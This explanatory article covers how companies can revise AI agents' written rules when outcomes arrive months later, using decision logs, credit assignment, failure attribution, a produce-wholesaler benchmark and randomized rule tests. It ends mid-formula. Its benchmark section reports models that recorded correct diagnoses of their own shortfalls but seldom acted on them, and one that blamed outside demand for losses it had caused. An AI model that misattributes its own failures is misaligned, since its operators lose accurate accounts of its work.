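# Revising an AI agent's operating rules when outcomes arrive late and are hard to attribute

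## Operating rules, late outcomes and why the two are hard to connect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as looking up records, running other software or writing to a customer, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. Companies use agents to answer support calls, change bookings and write code. The agents usually work under written instructions that people can edit like any other text.

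An operating rule is one of those instructions. It governs what the agent does in a type of situation, and changing it does not require retraining the model. For example, "Ask the customer to confirm before changing a booking" is an operating rule, but the model's general ability to read a booking is not. An agent's full set of operating rules is its rule book, which research papers also call a playbook, a policy or a memory.

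The rules exist to bring about some result, called the final outcome, such as a customer still being with the company six months later. When the outcome comes quickly, revising a rule is easy. For example, if an instruction file gives a coding agent the wrong test command, the test fails within minutes and a programmer corrects the line. But many outcomes come months later and also depend on luck and on causes that have nothing to do with the agent, so it is hard to tell which rule, if any, helped or hurt.

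### Where an agent finds its rules

The simplest place for a rule is the system prompt, the text that an operator puts ahead of every conversation. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used τ²-bench, which tests whether an agent can handle a simulated customer's requests under a company's written policy. The benchmark's standard agent has the whole policy in its system prompt. Zhang, Ren and colleagues instead divided the airline and retail policies into "skills", short documents that the agent opens only when it needs them. They also logged which documents the agent had read before each change to the database, so an editor can tell whether a rule was missing or the agent never opened the document containing it.

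Coding agents mostly take their rules from files stored beside the code. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. Anthropic advises keeping this file under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less well. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 software projects in which AI agents had submitted code and found at least one such file in 66% of the more popular projects and 50% of the less popular ones. Customer service has an equivalent. Decagon's *from sops to agent operating procedures* describes plain-language procedures for tasks such as refunds and identity checks, which the company's software compiles into workflows.

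*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a playbook as a list of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, which record how many times the agent marked it helpful and how many times harmful. The entries are kept separate because a model can lose information when it rewrites all its notes at once. In one test, a model rewrote all its accumulated notes at every step, and in a single step they shrank from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model had reached with no notes.

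Stored lessons are the least formal kind of rule. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent searches an external memory of short WHEN–THEN lessons (when this situation comes up, then do this) during a conversation. A lesson can therefore affect a case only if the agent looks for it and finds it.

### Changing a rule and retraining a model

Retraining changes the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. According to Tablan and colleagues, this requires training infrastructure, risks the model losing old abilities as it gains new ones, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks with every update. An operating rule is text, so people can read it, replace it in an afternoon and restore the old version the next day.

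A rule can also stay useful after the model it was meant for is replaced. Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 the lessons each other had accumulated on banking tasks. Compared with having no memory, Mistral improved by 22 percentage points and Claude by about 7.

When Zhang, Ren and colleagues tried new rules and further training separately on the same small model, the rules supplied missing facts and the training made the model more consistent. On airline tasks that the model had never solved, the success rate rose to 27% with the new rules and to 5% with the training. On airline and retail tasks that it had always solved, the model still succeeded 95 to 99% of the time after training and 87 to 93% of the time with the new rules.

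Writing a rule does not guarantee that the agent follows it. Anthropic's documentation describes instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration", and recommends program code for any action that must never happen. When Zhang, Ren and colleagues had the model diagnose its own failed conversations, it attributed 56% of the failures to guidance that was missing, unclear or unopened. In the other 44%, by its account, the agent had read clear guidance and had not followed it. A small model's diagnosis of its own failures is imprecise, but even a rough split like this means that a bad outcome is weak evidence of a bad rule.

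### A refund rule with a six-month wait

Suppose a support agent handles 1,000 cancellation calls a month for a subscription service. One of its rules lets it offer a fee refund at its discretion. The final outcome is whether the caller is still a customer six months later, and 60% are. The company wants to know whether to keep the refund rule, narrow it to certain callers or drop it.

The company can also look at a much earlier result, which is whether the caller had agreed to stay by the end of the call. This is an early signal, which researchers also call a proxy or a surrogate. It is measured soon after the agent acts and used in place of the final outcome. The early signal is tempting because six difficulties make it hard to connect the refund rule to the six-month figure.

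The most obvious difficulty is delay. If the company rewrites the rule on 1 January, the first callers reach the six-month mark on 1 July. By then the agent has handled about 6,000 calls under a rule nobody has been able to check.

Callers stay or leave for their own reasons, so the share who stay also varies by chance from month to month, even if nothing about the agent changes. With 1,000 independent callers a month and a true rate of 60%, the standard deviation of the monthly share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. Roughly one month in twenty would therefore fall outside the range from 57 to 63% by chance alone. A rule that raised retention by two points would be worth having but very hard to detect in any single month.

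Confounding is harder to spot, because more data does not remove it. It occurs when a third factor influences both whether the agent applied a rule and how the case turned out. If the agent gives refunds only to the angriest callers, refunded callers may leave more often than the rest even though every refund helped, because angry callers were already more likely to leave. The refund rule makes this problem more likely by letting the agent give refunds "at its discretion".

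Other rules can also affect the outcome. A caller who received a refund may also have gone through a shorter identity check and heard about a cheaper plan, and the company gets a single yes-or-no outcome for all three. The rules may also conflict. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects that kept instruction files in more than one format, and found 62 pairs whose guidance would lead agents to behave differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, when two instructions conflict in Claude Code, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

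Some outcomes never enter the records. If a caller hangs up before the agent can identify the account, the record of that call will never include whether the caller was still a customer six months later.

Finally, the world changes during the wait. If a rival cuts its prices in April, the market has changed by the time the company reads the results from January's callers. The model behind the agent may change too. Claude Code now includes an audit that searches instruction files for, among other things, rules written for older models.

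A case from April 2026 shows several of these difficulties together, although feedback was fast. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to its products between 4 March and 16 April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one contained a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and one added a system prompt rule limiting the length of replies. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline in quality. At first the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

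The length rule had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only after they ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. They withdrew the rule on 20 April, four days after its release. Anthropic could rerun its tests at will and hear from users within days, but the company with the refund rule can do neither for the outcome it cares about.

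### Credit assignment

AI researchers call the general problem credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier decision or rule contributed to a later outcome. In AI, the idea goes back to a 1961 statement by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) still cites that statement for agents that run a business over weeks of delayed feedback. Minsky's example was a chess program that learns only whether it won or lost, although a vast number of internal decisions led to that result. Giving every decision an equal share of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent of each other, and Minsky thought that systems whose decisions are that independent could not solve hard problems.

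Minsky also described a program by Friedberg that was meant to learn to write very short computer programs. Whenever one of these short programs worked, Friedberg's system credited each of its instructions individually, making them more likely to appear again. The system solved some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that this was because the credit belonged to groups of instructions that work together.

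Rule books have the same structure. A refund rule may work only because another rule has the agent first ask why the caller is leaving. A score for the refund rule alone would then mislead the company, whether it was high or low.

### Who does the revising

People still revise many rule books by hand, and not often. Shanto and colleagues traced the history of 448 instruction files and found that the typical file had one author and two recorded changes. In all 16 subject categories, people added more headings than they removed. What prompts a change varies with the tool. For GitHub Copilot's instruction files, 48.2% of updates came within 14 days of an agent's code submission that had failed or had drawn heavy review. Shanto and colleagues caution that this timing does not establish why people made the updates. If recent, visible failures do prompt revision, a refund rule that slowly loses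 customers could go unrevised for a long time.

Agents also edit their own rules. Claude Code writes itself notes based on users' corrections, and the agent that Tablan and colleagues built writes a lesson after each conversation.

In another arrangement, a second model, or a second copy of the same one, edits the rules. Zhang, Hu and colleagues divide the work among a Generator that attempts the task, a Reflector that draws lessons from the attempt and a Curator that turns the lessons into playbook entries. In the airline and retail study, the editor was the untrained version of the agent's own model. Over two rounds it produced 51 lasting rules, and the skill documents grew by 69% in retail and 83% in airline. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a commercial version called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganizes its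 memory. The customer chooses whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

### Fast revision and slow outcomes

Automatic revision works well in published tests, but the test conditions explain a good deal of that success. On τ²-bench, a program gives an immediate and always correct verdict by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one when the conversation ends. Tablan and colleagues told their agent only whether it had succeeded, and its success rate on a first attempt at a task and three repeats, taken together, rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. They note that they did not address how noisy feedback is in a real deployment.

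If the same kind of loop were applied to the refund rule and revised the rule book every night, it would make about 180 revisions before the first six-month result existed. Each version would govern about 33 calls, few enough that chance alone can move the share of callers who stay by 17 points in either direction. The final outcomes would therefore provide almost no evidence about any one version.

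Until the late outcomes arrive, the loop has only the early signal to run on. A rule that offers everyone a refund would probably raise the share of callers who agree to stay, so it would look like an improvement that same night, even if most of those callers took the money and cancelled two months later. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated business, optimizing quick single-item measures similarly raised the daily scores but lowered the 90-day result. This familiar hazard is known as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes the target. The company can quickly restore the rule's old wording, but it cannot recover the refunds it has paid or the customers it has lost.

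When outcomes take months to arrive, a slower process works better. The company first records which version of the refund rule applied to each call and what the agent did, so that it can trace a result in July to a decision in January. It then measures the rule's effect across many calls, using early signals with care while it waits and accounting for callers who drop out of the records. If the evidence is strong enough to justify a change, the company tests the new wording on some of the calls before the agent uses it on all of them. After the release, it monitors both the early signal and the six-month figure in case they start to diverge.

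## Tracing one outcome back to a decision and a rule

Suppose a caller accepts a refund from the support agent on 12 January and cancels in July anyway. To learn from the cancellation, the company needs to know what the agent saw in January, which rule it was following and what else it could have done. By July, most of that information is gone. The account record shows the caller's current plan, someone has reworded the refund rule twice, and a newer model may be answering the calls. A decision log preserves the January information by recording it when the agent acts.

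### What a decision log has to hold

The log should start with the state the agent saw: the conversation so far, the account details and the results of any lookups. These need to be copies, because a link to the account record will show the record as it is in July. The log also needs the version of the model, the version of each rule in force and a list of the rules the agent opened. Without the versions, the cancellation cannot be evidence for or against any particular wording.

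The record also includes the options the agent considered, such as a full refund, a cheaper plan or no offer, and the probability that it would choose the one it chose. Later comparisons depend on this probability. If the agent offers a refund to 40% of callers of a certain kind, the company can compare them with similar callers who weren't offered one, which it can't do if the agent offers a refund to all of them. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the company can estimate the probability by running the saved input, say, 20 times and counting the refund offers.

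Finally, the agent should state what it expects, for example a 70% chance that this caller will still be a customer in six months. The company can learn little from one forecast, but with several hundred it can check whether about 70% of the callers with a 70% forecast stayed. If only half did, the agent is misjudging its callers, even if each decision looked sensible on its own.

The software around the agent should write the log, because agents are unreliable at keeping their own records. Bansal and colleagues ran models for 90 simulated days with a notebook that rejected any entry over 4,000 bytes. Gemini 4 Argon kept trying to rewrite the whole notebook at once, and in 15 of its 54 runs it went at least 40 consecutive days without saving a note.

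A company also can't count on recovering the agent's reasons afterwards from the model provider, because most commercial providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found 91 decisions where two OpenAI models had written in their notebooks why they were holding back an order. The provider's summaries explained none of them. DeepSeek's model, whose full reasoning is available, explained 43 of 45 such decisions in that reasoning.

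### Outcome bias

With a good log, a reviewer can revisit the January call and judge whether the refund was a sensible offer. But the reviewer also knows that the customer left, which is hard to ignore. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knew about the decision.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating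 by 0.70 on average. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the same bias.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful in two ways. If the judge lacks some of the information the decision maker had, a bad result is a reasonable hint that the information was unfavourable. Outcomes also help with future decisions of the same kind, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck teaches something about its make-up. A complete decision log largely removes the first use, since the reviewer can see what the agent saw. The second remains, but a single outcome adds very little. If 300 of 400 callers who got refund offers have stayed and the next one leaves, the rate falls from 75.0% to 74.8%.

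Language models can make a similar mistake when they write their own rules. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models in 256 invented settings, each offering a choice between two tools. A log of several hundred past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80 to 93% of the time and the other 50 to 70%. In some trials, the better tool had just failed by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson and the full log and chose a tool. It picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it saw an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

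The models varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of these trials, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Much of the effect came from settings in which it was unclear from the log whether one failure made another more likely, so some of those choices were defensible. Lucky successes of the worse tool did almost no harm.

Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the instruction for writing lessons. Adding a note to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand cut the error rate to 7.5%. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, with an explicit option to say that nothing needs to change, cut it to 3.1%. Neither change helped every model, but a company whose agent writes its own lessons could adopt the second in an afternoon.

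Another precaution is to hide the outcome from the reviewer, even an automatic one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied model judges that can inspect an agent's work with tools before giving a verdict. A casual remark that the agent might not have finished the task reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. A reviewer of the January call should therefore record a verdict before learning that the customer left.

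### From one score per case to credit for each step

A bad rule can still produce a sound decision, so the company also needs to know how much the refund offer contributed to the results. Most recent work on measuring such contributions comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but the same methods can apply to rules.

The simplest method gives the whole case one score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) runs an agent several times on the same task, compares each run's final result with the group's average, and assigns the difference to every step of the run. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, that in a long task this penalizes one bad action at the third turn and the dozens of good actions after it equally. Agents' tasks typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns.

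*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long tasks and finds throughout them that a single result at the end becomes less informative as the task gets longer. Researchers have responded by building signals for individual steps. One way is to compare runs in which the agent reaches the same situation but then acts differently. If the customers on two calls both mention a cheaper rival, and the agent offers a refund on only one call, the later difference in results is evidence about that step.

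### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned the usual question around. Instead of asking what tends to follow an action, they start from the result and ask how much more common the action was among cases that ended that way. One of their formulas is

credit = average of (1 − π/h) × result,

where the average covers the cases in which the agent took the action. Here π is how often the agent takes the action in that situation, and h is how often it had taken the action in the cases that ended with that result. If the action was no more common before this result than in general, h equals π and the credit is zero.

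Suppose the agent offers refunds to 400 of its 1,000 callers, so π = 0.4. Of those 400 callers, 300 stay. Of the 600 who get no offer, 300 also stay. Half of all the callers who stay therefore got an offer, so h = 0.5. For a caller who stays, the factor is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. A caller who stays counts as 1 and a caller who leaves counts as 0, so those who leave add nothing to the average. Since 75% of the callers who get an offer stay, the average for that group is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

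Subtracting the overall retention rate, 60%, from the 75% rate among callers who got the offer gives the same figure. The two calculations agree because, by Bayes' rule, h = π × 0.75/0.60, so π/h = 0.60/0.75. Multiplying (1 − π/h) by 0.75 therefore gives 0.75 − 0.60.

The offer's 15-point credit is measured against the agent's usual behaviour, which already includes refunds for 40% of callers. Making no offer has a credit of 50% − 60%, or −10 points, so the difference between offering a refund and not offering one is 25 points. If the offers caused that difference, dropping the refund rule would lower overall retention from 60% to 50%.

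The factor of 0.2 also shows how little we can learn from one outcome. At the overall rate of 60%, 240 of the 400 callers with offers would have stayed, but 300 did. The extra 60 are a fifth of those who stayed, but the calculation doesn't identify which callers they were.

Subtraction is easier for a single yes-or-no decision, but the hindsight form becomes useful when a case contains many actions and many later events. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that older methods often give actions more credit just for being closer to the result. A hindsight estimate depends on whether the action made the result more likely, so a routine email in June need not get more credit than an offer in January.

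This arithmetic doesn't establish that the refund caused anyone to stay. The table below shows how the same totals can arise when refunds have no effect. In this example, long-standing customers stay 80% of the time and newer ones 40%, with or without a refund, but the agent makes most of its offers to long-standing customers.

| Customers | Refund offers | Stayed after an offer | No offer | Stayed without an offer |
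|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing | 350 | 280 (80%) | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Newer | 50 | 20 (40%) | 450 | 180 (40%) |
| All | 400 | 300 (75%) | 600 | 300 (50%) |

The formula still gives the refund 15 points when applied to everyone at once. The original definition requires applying it within each group, which gives zero because π and h are both 0.7 among long-standing customers and both 0.1 among newer ones. The company can make this correction only if the log shows how long each caller had been a customer.

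The missing fact can reverse the answer, as Zhang proves with a small example that translates easily to refunds. Suppose the agent offers a refund exactly when a caller sounds upset, the log does not record tone, and every caller stays. Refunds help if the upset callers would have left without one and the calm callers would have stayed either way. But they do harm if the upset callers would have stayed anyway and a refund would have prompted the calm ones to leave. Both cases produce the same log, so no analysis of it can show whether refunds help or harm.

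### How current methods estimate credit

The formula is hard to apply to a language-model agent because its actions are free text, and there are too many possible sentences to work out how often it would choose each. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that puts the successful ending into the model's input and uses the model itself to estimate how probable each earlier action is, given that ending. Actions more probable than the run's average receive more credit, and HCAPO adds this credit to the score for the whole run.

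With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 66.1% under GRPO to 73.8%. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, the success rate rose from 77.6% to 91.4%. These gains show that the credit scores are useful for training on average, but the score for any particular step could still be wrong. The method reveals the ending before it scores the steps, the same arrangement that misled Baron and Hershey's students.

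*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates h/π without querying the model. In tasks where an action always has the same effect, h/π equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. The method estimates both chances by pooling many runs of a task and merging identical situations. It beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points on ALFWorld, and also did best among the methods compared on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

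Like the published tests of automatic revision, all three give a result as soon as the task ends. They also let the agent repeat a task from the same starting point, whereas no two callers are identical and an offer that keeps one can lose another.

### Automatic failure attribution

A related line of research, called failure attribution, looks for the mistake in a single failed run instead of relying on averages. The usual test is Who&When, which *FALAT* (2026) describes as 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines that step as the one "whose correction would have avoided the failure" and distinguishes it from the point where the run first went off course. Its own analysis of 95 failed runs found that fewer than half, 40, first went off course with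 a decision.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well models find the step responsible for a failure when simply asked. The best result was 52% on the shorter runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39% on the longer runs, from Claude Opus 4.8. The scores on the longer runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set had only 28 of them. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly in 82% of the longer runs.

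Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activity of small models contains more information about the failing step than their answers do. A simple classifier applied to the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model identified the step in 48% of the shorter runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14%. This suggests that better ways of extracting the answer could still improve accuracy considerably.

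More elaborate methods have made modest progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the final result back through the handoffs between agents and gives a model only the relevant steps. The model then judges each action by the information available at that step, a standard people often neglect because of outcome bias. CoLFA was 1.8 to 3.3 points more accurate than the best earlier method in each of its four main comparisons and used 66 to 90% less text. The comparisons covered Who&When and a harder collection whose runs average 156 steps.

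Much higher scores come from tests on artificial failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on labelled failures. It found the exact step 90.9% of the time on Who&When Pro, where researchers deliberately insert an error into a run. On 218 natural failures its accuracy was 27.1%, which was still better than the methods it was compared with. A company reading an attribution tool's accuracy figure should therefore check whether the test failures were natural or inserted.

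A tool that sees only the customer's request and the agent's final reply has an even harder task. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. When the faults left the reply unchanged, a model judge flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the correct runs just as often. Such a judge can't reliably catch an agent that skips the identity check and then writes a good reply.

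Failure attribution also assumes there is a mistake to find, which is reasonable when a program crashes. But in the refund example, 40% of callers leave within six months, many after a call with no mistake in it. A tool that always selects the most suspicious step will select one from those calls too, and anyone who rewrites rules on that basis will be fixing mistakes that didn't occur.

### SMB Bench: acting on delayed consequences

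So far, someone other than the agent has done the analysis. Bansal and colleagues tested whether agents can trace delayed consequences to their own decisions while still on the job. In their benchmark, SMB Bench (November 2026), a model buys fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with standing accounts. Each morning the model starts a new conversation, with only the business records and its own notebook carried over from the day before. It checks suppliers' prices, places orders and decides whether to protect each account against shortages. For protected accounts, the simulator covers any missing goods at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

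Six businesses each come in three versions that look identical on the first morning. The first is a normal quarter. In the second, customers who receive less than they ordered order less in future without saying so, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce an account's volume by two-thirds. The third adds a supplier whose late deliveries and cancellations rise sharply from day 21. Sixteen models played each of the 18 versions three times, which produced 859 valid runs. Only three models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that uses no notes.

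| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Solver with perfect knowledge of the future | $16,923 |
| Scripted version of an expert's practices | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

To see why, the researchers read the notes and reasoning of nine models in the 323 quarters where shortfalls drove customers away. In 69 of these quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own earlier shortfalls. It also protected all six accounts within three mornings of that note in only 12 quarters (3.7% of the 323). The second figure somewhat understates how well the models did, because some had protected most accounts from the start and had little left to change. But 12 of 69 is still a poor rate of follow-through. Grok 4.7 made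 the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed falling orders on outside demand, and it did not turn on protection until day 71.

The gap between notes and actions was just as wide for ordinary stock decisions. In 107 of 136 cases where a model had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of the forecast amount. An agent can ignore its own correct lesson just as it can ignore a clear rule, so the log of its later actions is the place to check whether its behaviour changed.

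The researchers also drew two new rules from the records of four businesses: protect every account from the first day, and never stock more of an item than will sell before its price has to come down. They added both to the instructions of an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and tested it on a fifth business. The average result rose from a loss of $967 a quarter to a profit of $1,216, but results improved by $10,616 in quarters with easily lost customers and worsened by $9,346 in normal quarters. The value of the two rules therefore depends on which kind of quarter is more common.

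The results depended heavily on the wording of the protection rule. An earlier version let the agent drop protection where local prices made it "clearly uneconomic". When the researchers restored that exception, the agent went back to switching protection on and off item by item. Shortfalls reached 456 kg a quarter, compared with 8 to 16 kg without the exception, and the average result was a loss of $4,473. The support agent can offer refunds "at its discretion", which similarly lets it decide case by case.

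On a sixth business, a trained version of the model kept its customers protected but spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, against $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues think the stock limit was a more likely cause of the high spending than the protection rule, which triggers those purchases. The limit left the business with 0.89 days of stock on average, when suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver.

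### Replaying a decision

SMB Bench can settle some of these questions because it can restore any saved morning exactly. An analyst can go back to day 40, change one order and rerun the simulation from there with the same later demand and deliveries. Any difference in the final profit comes from the changed order and whatever followed from it.

Bansal and colleagues used this to check 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written after a shortage that it should buy more, but the models had raised their orders in 8 of them. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the noted orders in place, the quarter's result improved by 1.3 to 2.7% of sales, so the diagnoses were right and failing to act on them had cost money.

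Zhang shows that such a comparison measures a causal effect if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same procedure afterwards. Feeding an old transcript back into a model does not meet that condition, because it restores the text but not the world outside the conversation. Zhang also recommends running the unchanged branch several times to see how much results vary without any change.

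A company could apply part of this to the January call by using the state saved in the log to rerun the call under a new version of the refund rule and see whether the agent still makes the offer. It could not find out whether the customer would then have stayed. A simulated customer would only give the answer that its designers had built in.

The same limit applies to SMB Bench. Its shortfalls drive customers away because the designers wrote that rule, and all six businesses follow one model of a produce wholesaler. The designers also kept only 18 of 42 candidate tasks, choosing those whose delayed effects were large enough to matter in at least four of the six businesses. Real delayed effects may often be smaller and harder to notice. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how agents respond to delayed consequences than about how customers behave.

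In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found a method that needs no simulator. On day 2, it protected two of the six accounts. On day 10, it compared them with the other four, which had suffered shortfalls. Orders from those four had dropped by 40 to 50%, while the protected two were ordering as much as before. A general fall in demand would have affected all six accounts, so the comparison ruled out that explanation, which had misled Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon protected the other four accounts that morning.

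The two accounts might still have differed from the other four in some way that mattered. Choosing them at random would have reduced that doubt. Six accounts were enough only because the effect was enormous. They would be too few to detect the two-point change in retention that a refund rule might bring.

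## Measuring what a rule does across many cases

Comparing customer retention before and after a new refund rule can give a badly wrong answer about the rule's effect. It is still the easiest method, because the company already has both numbers and doesn't need to plan anything.

### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

Companies are most likely to rewrite a rule after a bad month. If the true retention rate is 60% and only 57% of one month's callers stay, the next month will probably be closer to 60% even if the new wording does nothing. If it returns to 60%, the rewrite will appear to have raised retention by three points. This is regression to the mean, in which a group picked for an extreme result usually has a more ordinary one when measured again. Failed calls show the same effect, since some would succeed on a second try under the old rules.

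*Health Care Hotspotting* (Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. The study randomly assigned 800 patients who kept returning to hospital in Camden, New Jersey, to usual care or to a programme of visits from nurses and social workers. The share of the programme's patients admitted to hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after joining than in the six months before, but admissions fell by a similar amount under usual care. Within 180 days of discharge, 62.3% of the programme's patients and 61.7% of the others had been readmitted. An earlier baseline even reversed the before-and-after result, since the share of the programme's patients admitted was 29 points higher after joining than in the period 12 to 18 months before.

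Other things change along with the rule. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports two studies of a career-reflection agent. The model stayed the same, but the system prompt and the participants both changed between studies, so any difference in the agent's behaviour "could come from the prompt, the population or both". A company has the same problem if it rewrites its refund rule in January and a rival cuts prices in April.

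### Assigning rule versions at random

The company can avoid these problems by using both versions at once. When someone calls for the first time, the software picks the old or new refund rule at random, records the choice in the decision log and keeps that caller on the same version for any later calls. Angry callers are equally likely to get either version, and the rival's price cut affects both groups. Apart from chance differences, the groups are also alike in things nobody recorded, such as tone of voice.

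The comparison has to include every caller assigned to each version, even those with whom the agent ignored the rule. If the agent mostly ignores the rule with difficult callers, leaving those calls out would bring the confounding back. Including them measures the effect of putting the new wording in the rule book, which is what the company is deciding whether to do.

Assignment by caller works less well if customers tell each other about refunds, or if the company has to train staff in each region before a new rule can start. The company can then switch whole regions to the new rule, one a month, in random order. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) finds this staggered design most convincing where an organization is already introducing a change in stages. Its main weakness is that calls under the new rule come later,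 on average, than calls under the old one, so a general trend in retention can look like an effect of the rule. Comparing regions that have and haven't switched in the same month avoids this problem. Most analyses also compare each region with its own past, which leaves them open to the trend, so they adjust for time. With only a few regions, one unusual region can also distort the result, so assignment by caller is better where possible.

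### A group kept on the old rules

A company that revises its rule book every month also needs to know whether the revisions are helping overall. It can keep a random 10% of callers on January's rule book while everyone else gets the latest one. After enrolling callers for a year and waiting six months for outcomes, the company can compare 1,200 callers under the old rules with 10,800 under the changing ones, which is enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points. The same model should serve both groups, or the comparison will mix the effect of the rules with the effect of a new model.

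Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, and mention changes to a chatbot's system prompt as a similar problem to theirs. They regard long-run experiments as the best evidence available, but note that the version under test often keeps changing. The experiment then measures the combined effect of a series of revisions, and working out what each one contributed remains an open problem. Keeping an old version running also takes engineering work and may deny some customers a better service. For the refund company, keeping some customers on the old rules would be a good way to check the revision process as a whole, but would help little in deciding which rule to change next.

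### Testing rules that interact

The effect of the refund rule may depend on the rule to ask first why the caller is leaving. Suppose refunds raise retention from 58% to 64% if the agent asks, and leave it at 58% if it doesn't. A test of the refund rule with the question always in place would show a gain of six percentage points. The company might later delete the question to shorten calls and lose the whole gain.

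A factorial design tests the two rules together. The software randomly switches each rule on or off, producing four groups. The company uses all the callers to estimate each rule's effect, averaged over the other rule being on and off, so it can estimate both average effects with the callers it would need for one. The interaction is the difference between the refund's effect with the question and its effect without the question, here six points. Measuring an interaction takes about four times as many callers as measuring an average effect of the same size.

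These designs are easy to run when results come quickly. Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 charts of 61 letter Es and asked which way each one faced. The full instructions contained a rule for working out the direction, along with general structure and a ban on free-form reasoning. Accuracy was 98.6% with the full instructions, 74.8% with a plain prompt and 50.1% with everything except the direction rule. Without that rule, the rest of the instructions therefore made accuracy worse than a plain prompt did. Removing only the ban on reasoning changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so nearly all of the gain came from the direction rule.

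On a second task, judging the orientation of breast X-rays, the direction rule's estimated benefit fell to 14.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.1 to 29.7. An effect measured in one setting may not carry over to another. Hu and colleagues estimate that a minimal test takes about 150 model calls and $15. A company could use such a test to compare two rules' effects on what the agent does, but not on whether customers stay.

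### How many callers a test needs

For two versions with retention rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of callers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

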